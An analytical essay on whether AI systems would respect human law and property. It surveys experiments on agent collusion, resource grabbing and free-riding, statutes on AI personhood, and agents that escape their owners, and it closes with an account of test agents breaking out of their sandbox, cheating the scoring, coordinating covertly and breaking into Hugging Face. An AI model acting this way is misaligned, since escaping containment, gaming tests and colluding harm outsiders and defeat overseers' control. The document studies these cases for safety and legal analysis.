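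Language model agents behaved worse under scarcity in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). The agents moved around a grid and needed energy to survive. When energy was plentiful, they reproduced and shared it. Several models attacked other agents to take their energy, and under extreme scarcity the attack rate in the strongest models passed 80 per cent. Nobody had told the agents that attacking was wrong, and they had no law to break, so the result does not show that models would break an existing law. It does count against the assumption that training on human text is enough to make them respect what others hold.

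Agents can also make rules for themselves, with mixed success. Piatti, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month doubled, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. After each catch the agents could discuss limits. Over 12 simulated months, most models emptied the lake. Even the best of the 15 models kept its resources from running out in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents overused the resource by roughly a fifth more when they could not hold discussions. Asking them to consider what would happen if everybody took the same amount helped considerably. Sharing a resource is harder than choosing a side of the road, because each agent gains by breaking the limit while others keep it.

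In *Project Sid* (2024), a start-up called Altera gave agents in the video game Minecraft a written constitution that required them to pay a fifth of their goods into a common chest. They broadly complied. When some agents campaigned against the tax and a vote lowered it, the others paid less. The agents followed the law but also changed it through its own procedures, as AI systems with votes might do to tax rules that protect human owners.

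Price-fixing is a better test of whether agents keep a rule that costs them money. Sellers can charge more if they coordinate instead of competing, and most countries forbid them to agree on prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents based on GPT-4 repeatedly set prices for rival products. Without being told to collude, the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the instructions added that undercutting a rival usually sells more units, agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price. The agents had no way to talk to each other, so they made no agreement of the kind the law usually punishes.

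Agents break rules against collusion more plainly when they can communicate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo, Vazquez and colleagues (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and that the amount of collusion varied with the model and with pressure from overseers. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported on a contest in which several models each ran a simulated vending machine business. The models were told to do whatever it took to have the most money after a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its rivals proposing common prices, and later congratulated itself when they raised theirs. It also showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation, so it is unclear whether it would have done the same with real customers.

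*Institutional AI* (2026) compared ways of stopping AI agents from colluding as they sold goods in a simulated market, with 90 runs under each of three regimes. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program checked for signs of collusion and applied published penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs.

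McAdams's account of law as an aid to coordination would predict this. A ban on price-fixing requires sellers to give up something they would all like, so announcing it doesn't change their interests. How far the result applies to human property depends on what AI systems would gain from seizing it. If each system loses more from the precedent than it gains, the law only has to serve as a reminder of their shared interest in leaving human property alone. If all of them gain, the law against seizure is like the ban on price-fixing, and somebody has to enforce it. In the experiment, a program outside the market enforced the ban. If AI systems held nearly all the power, the enforcers would be the same systems that stood to gain from the seizure.

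*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang, Sachan and colleagues, comes closest to testing how models choose between legal orders. In every round, each agent first chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group without sanctions. It then decided how much to contribute to a common pool that benefited everyone in its group. When economists ran this game with people, most avoided the group with sanctions at first, but nearly everyone eventually moved there because its members cooperated. Some models kept cooperation high throughout, some wavered or cooperated less over time, and others repeated one strategy whatever happened. Models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1 series, were among the worst cooperators.

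This result fits poorly with Assadi's argument, which relies on AI systems being far-sighted. A system that reasons better should see more clearly that a world without secure property would hurt it later. Here the extra reasoning seems to have helped models notice that they could benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves. Later models may do better, and a game of a few rounds gives a far-sighted player little reason to protect future gains. But people playing the same game learned to choose the group with enforcement.

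### A choice between legal orders

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole claim. A full test would need agents that own things under a working legal order, human owners with little power, a rival order that would leave the agents better off, and enough collective power among the agents to switch to it. The experiments on letters and days of the week involve conventions but no valuable property. The judging studies use real law, but the judge has no stake in it. The markets and simulated societies give agents something to gain, but at most offer them one rule to keep or break, or a choice between two small groups.

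Such an experiment could check some of the calculations behind the argument. Researchers could vary the human share of wealth to see whether agents leave small holdings alone more often than large ones. They could also vary whether the victims were all human or a mixture of humans and older AI systems, to see whether a clear dividing line reduces the agents' fear of being next. Replacing 20 unrelated models with 20 copies of one model would test how much the number of independent decisions matters.

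The results would still be hard to interpret, because developers train current models to obey the law and not to harm people. A model that left human property alone might be following its training rather than its interests. Researchers could partly address this by running the game twice, once with human victims and once with unnamed parties that were equally wealthy and equally powerless. If models spared only the humans, that would suggest an effect of training, which might not last through later generations of models. If they spared both, fear of setting a bad precedent would be a more likely explanation.

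## How deployed AI agents use and break the law

Businesses already give AI agents work that involves real contracts, statutes and courts. According to Kolt, these agents are subject to the law, use it, and increasingly help make and enforce it.

### A start-up staffed by agents

Kolt's example, which he insists is not hypothetical, is a start-up whose founder hires nobody and gives the work to AI agents. One agent collects market data from websites, another searches patent databases for ideas and builds a prototype, and a third writes revenue forecasts and an investor pitch. Nobody supervises them after the founder's first instructions. The agents might breach a website's terms of service, infringe a patent or mislead investors with overly optimistic forecasts. Nobody can sue the agents because they are not legal persons, and a court may hesitate to blame the founder for acts the founder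 neither ordered nor knew about. But the agents' conduct still either complies with the law or breaks it, so Kolt calls them de facto subjects of law.

The same agents need the law to get their work done. They obtain non-public market data and investors' money under contracts, and they may need a licence from a patent holder to build the prototype. If a supplier took payment and delivered nothing, an agent's next step would be to go to court. It has no standing to sue, but it could find a person who does. Kolt mentions websites such as Rent-A-Human, where agents can pay people to act for them.

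The start-up is a small example of why AI systems might keep human law. Its agents use contracts because suppliers, patent holders and investors expect them. But those parties, like the agents' employer, are all people or companies that people run. The claim about inherited law concerns a later time, when most of an agent's trading partners would be other AI systems, and the start-up cannot show what agents would do then.

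AI systems have also begun to produce law. In 2023 councillors in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters and learned only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and some American federal judges use it for research and for drafting opinions. This gives AI systems influence over changes in the law, and Kolt also worries about a "legal monoculture". Developers build most agents on a few models, so the agent that drafts a statute and the agent that later interprets it may share habits and mistakes.

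A monoculture of AI models partly helps coordination, because agents that read a clause the same way can predict one another better. But it is dangerous for human owners. If a single model advised the land registry, the tax office and the court, one misreading of a deed could pass through all three with nobody independent to catch it.

Officials now catch only some breaches of the law, but Kolt thinks AI agents might one day catch nearly all of them. Suppose a homeowner breaks five minor rules a year on building work, waste and tax forms, each with a $500 fine, and officials notice one breach in a hundred. The fines average $25 a year. If AI agents noticed every breach, the fines would total $2,500 a year. The homeowner's title to the house would be as good as before, but legislators wrote those rules on the assumption that people would usually get away with small mistakes.

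### Acting in somebody else's name

Today's agents follow inherited law and property largely because somebody else owns everything they use. An agent works through a company's accounts, on computers the company rents, and spends the company's money. If something goes wrong, whoever was harmed pursues the company. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided the case of a traveller who had been wrongly told by Air Canada's chatbot that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this a remarkable argument, and ordered Air Canada to pay.

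Contract law allowed for automated dealing well before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that 49 American states have adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that people use to act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and suggested in their commentary that courts could extend the definition to cover them. A federal act of 2000 also accepts contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Two AI agents can therefore make a valid contract today, but only on behalf of people or companies, who are the parties to it.

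*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the law on people who act for others, such as brokers and company directors, to identify the risks of AI agents. An agent has discretion, may not be loyal, and may know things that its principal, the party it acts for, does not. People usually deal with these risks by rewarding good work, watching for bad work and punishing it. Kolt doubts that this will be enough for AI agents that make very large numbers of decisions very fast, in ways nobody can interpret.

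A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell replied that AI agents are simply software, and that the people who built them badly or used them carelessly are at fault when they go wrong. This fairly describes who pays now, and the Air Canada decision fits it, but it doesn't answer Kolt's concern. Making a company pay changes what an agent does only if the company can control the agent.

Payment systems for agents also rely on existing institutions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol attaches a signed record of what the user authorised, and works with ordinary cards and bank transfers. The x402 system from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets a program pay a website directly, usually in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that a company promises to redeem for dollars. The companies behind the main stablecoins freeze tokens at the request of courts and police. As more merchants accept such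 payments, they become more useful to agents, and their use by agents gives more merchants a reason to accept them. Increasing returns of this kind produce lock-in, and here they favour human money.

An agent could still escape its owner. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* discusses a March 2026 paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley about an agent that would earn its own revenue, hold it in a digital wallet whose keys it controlled, buy its own computing power and copy itself. ITWeb argues that all four capabilities are already on sale, so building an agent that nobody can switch off only requires deciding to buy them. That probably understates the difficulty, because the parts would have to keep working together for a long time without help.

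If such an agent existed, it would control money without legal title to it. It would still need customers, and suppliers willing to take its money, so it would have reason to follow many human rules. But a person it had harmed would have no owner to sue. A court could only try to freeze its tokens or order its supplier to turn off the machines.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Companies can own property because the law treats them as persons. It does not treat AI systems as persons, and several American states have passed statutes to keep it that way. Idaho acted first, in 2022. Its law, reproduced in Idaho Code's *Personhood status* (2023), provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota followed in 2023. Since May 2024, Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) has barred government bodies from granting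 or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects.

Utah defines personhood as the rights and obligations of a person, so its ban on AI personhood rules out legal duties for AI systems as well as rights. Some scholars want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly, so that an agent, and not only its owner, could break the law. The statute is as much an obstacle to that proposal as it is to letting AI systems own land.

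More states have considered such laws in 2026. In April, Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" throughout its code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2, but the bill stalled. In June its sponsor, Representative Maynard, still hoped to revive some of his ideas on AI, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). An Ohio bill goes further. It would ban marrying an AI system or appointing one to a management post, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). It would also stop AI systems from owning property. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026.

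Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, counted at least nine states with such laws or bills in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). He found that none would expire or require a scientific review. Many legislators were concerned with things other than AI. A Washington bill, for example, followed a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights. Three states copied Utah's definitions and its list of 11 excluded categories. Rost proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them.

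His main complaint is that the laws settle whether AI systems are conscious, which matters less for property, since companies own land and nobody thinks they have feelings. The statutes have a greater effect on the proposals by Assadi and by Salib and Goldstein, which need AI systems to own things before they become powerful. The statutes also write into law the sharp line between humans and AI systems that Grace feared.

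Those statutes may be easier to get around than they appear, because they don't stop an AI system from running a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, in some states, a person could set up a limited liability company, commit it in its founding agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then resign. The company would own property and have no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. If they did, a share or land register would list the company like any other, and an AI system looking for human owners to rob could not always tell from the register which owners were human.

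### Instructions to obey the law

Developers also tell their models to respect the law. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs them to comply with applicable laws. In the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the rule of law is one of many values for Claude to weigh. Kolt points out that obeying the law isn't among the "hard constraints", the few rules Claude must never break. Several Claude models helped write the constitution, so AI systems have already helped write rules that apply to them.

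Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a rule could in principle require every model's constitution to open with a common section that takes precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could be about obeying the law.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose, as part of a broader programme, designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to them if they were human. An agent marketing a product would make no fraudulent claims, and one building a website would respect copyright, whether or not the law covered the agent. Kolt and colleagues see some support for this in recent laws in California and New York, which refer to conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. They present obeying the law as a minimum that other safety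 work would add to.

The programme leaves developers with hard choices, such as whether an agent should follow the law where its servers are, where its user lives or where its actions have effects. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is difficult to define for a machine. If developers chose differently, their agents could all be law-abiding and still follow different laws. This would matter less for a house, whose location usually determines which law applies, than for software or a share in a foreign company.

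### Obedience and expectation

A model that obeys the law because its developer trained it to is poor evidence that AI systems would settle on human law by themselves. If other systems stopped obeying the law, a model whose training had fully succeeded would still obey it, whereas a system that obeyed only because it expected the others to would stop.

Legal theorists have drawn a related distinction between people. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed looking at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what would happen to him if he broke it. Hart thought that in a healthy legal system many people also use the rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. Kolt would prefer AI systems that treat rules as standards, because he doubts that punishment would work on systems that care only about the consequences of breaking them. Developers may not want to build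 in penalties that lose them business, people may be unable to switch off a system more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat of being switched off would deter it.

He also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier's warning about an AI system given the world's financial data, all its laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects such a system to find loopholes that people might never notice. Hart's kind of system would try to respect the purpose of the law as well as its wording. Kolt calls building one "a tall order", since developers struggle to make models follow even a user's instructions reliably.

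Training could still make a convention more secure. In the switching example, a move to the rival order needed more than 40 per cent of all power. If systems with 30 per cent of power would keep human law whatever the others did, the plotters would need more than 57 per cent of the remaining power. If these loyal systems held 60 per cent or more, the plotters could never get enough, and even a purely selfish system would do best to keep human law. Human owners would not need every developer to succeed in training loyal systems, provided the loyal systems kept their share of power.

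This protection would last only as long as developers, or AI systems training their successors, kept up the training. Assadi expects values to drift over those generations. The protection is also hard to check. Kolt's laboratory has built tests of whether agents engage in insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright infringement. He reports that telling an agent to obey the law sometimes improves the results, though the written ban in *Institutional AI* did not reliably do so. Many agents can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good score may overstate how well they obey the law once deployed.

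### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of agents acting together outside the law came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

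Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, according to Redwood Research.

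Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had a shared way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents also made rules for the board. ITWeb lists personal mailboxes, a vocabulary for putting another agent's plan on hold or vetoing it, and signed messages, which the agents introduced after some began impersonating others.

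These rules fit the theory of conventions well. Agents that had to work together settled on common rules within hours, borrowing them from human offices and cryptography. This supports the expectation that AI systems would draw on what they have learned from people. But the agents followed these rules only among themselves, and did not respect Hugging Face's legal right to keep them out. AI systems that used human contracts with one another but stopped honouring humans' property deeds would be doing something similar on a far larger scale.

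According to ITWeb, the agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions. Some wrote this and joined anyway. A few refused, but that didn't stop the others. By Grace's reasoning, a plot with 700 independent members would very probably have come to light early. But the activity went on for six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out on 13 July, until OpenAI's monitoring flagged it. The likely reason is that the attackers were copies of two models from one developer, so their decisions were far from independent.

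The same fact limits how much the incident reveals about AI systems in general. Systems from rival developers, with different training and owners, might find it harder to trust one another or agree on a goal. The agents were also in an unusual situation. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says the protections on its public products would have detected the attack. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and many agents had tasks that could not be completed as instructed. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* pointed out that the scoring didn't count harm to outsiders.

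Infosecurity Magazine describes the attack as a search for the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents were trying to do well on a test, not choosing between legal orders or trying to take anyone's wealth, though they did use other people's computers without permission. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any of its public models or data.

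The agents in the attack owned nothing and had no trading partners to lose. Assadi's argument and Salib and Goldstein's both imply that AI systems in that position will have little reason to respect other people's property, so the attack is compatible with both arguments but does not test them. It is stronger evidence against the view that present training is enough by itself, because developers had trained these models to respect the law in ordinary use, and the models stopped doing so under pressure to pass a test.

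One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. The legal consequences fall on OpenAI, the only party with money or a legal identity. The most anyone could do to the agents was shut them down, and their runs would have ended with the test anyway.
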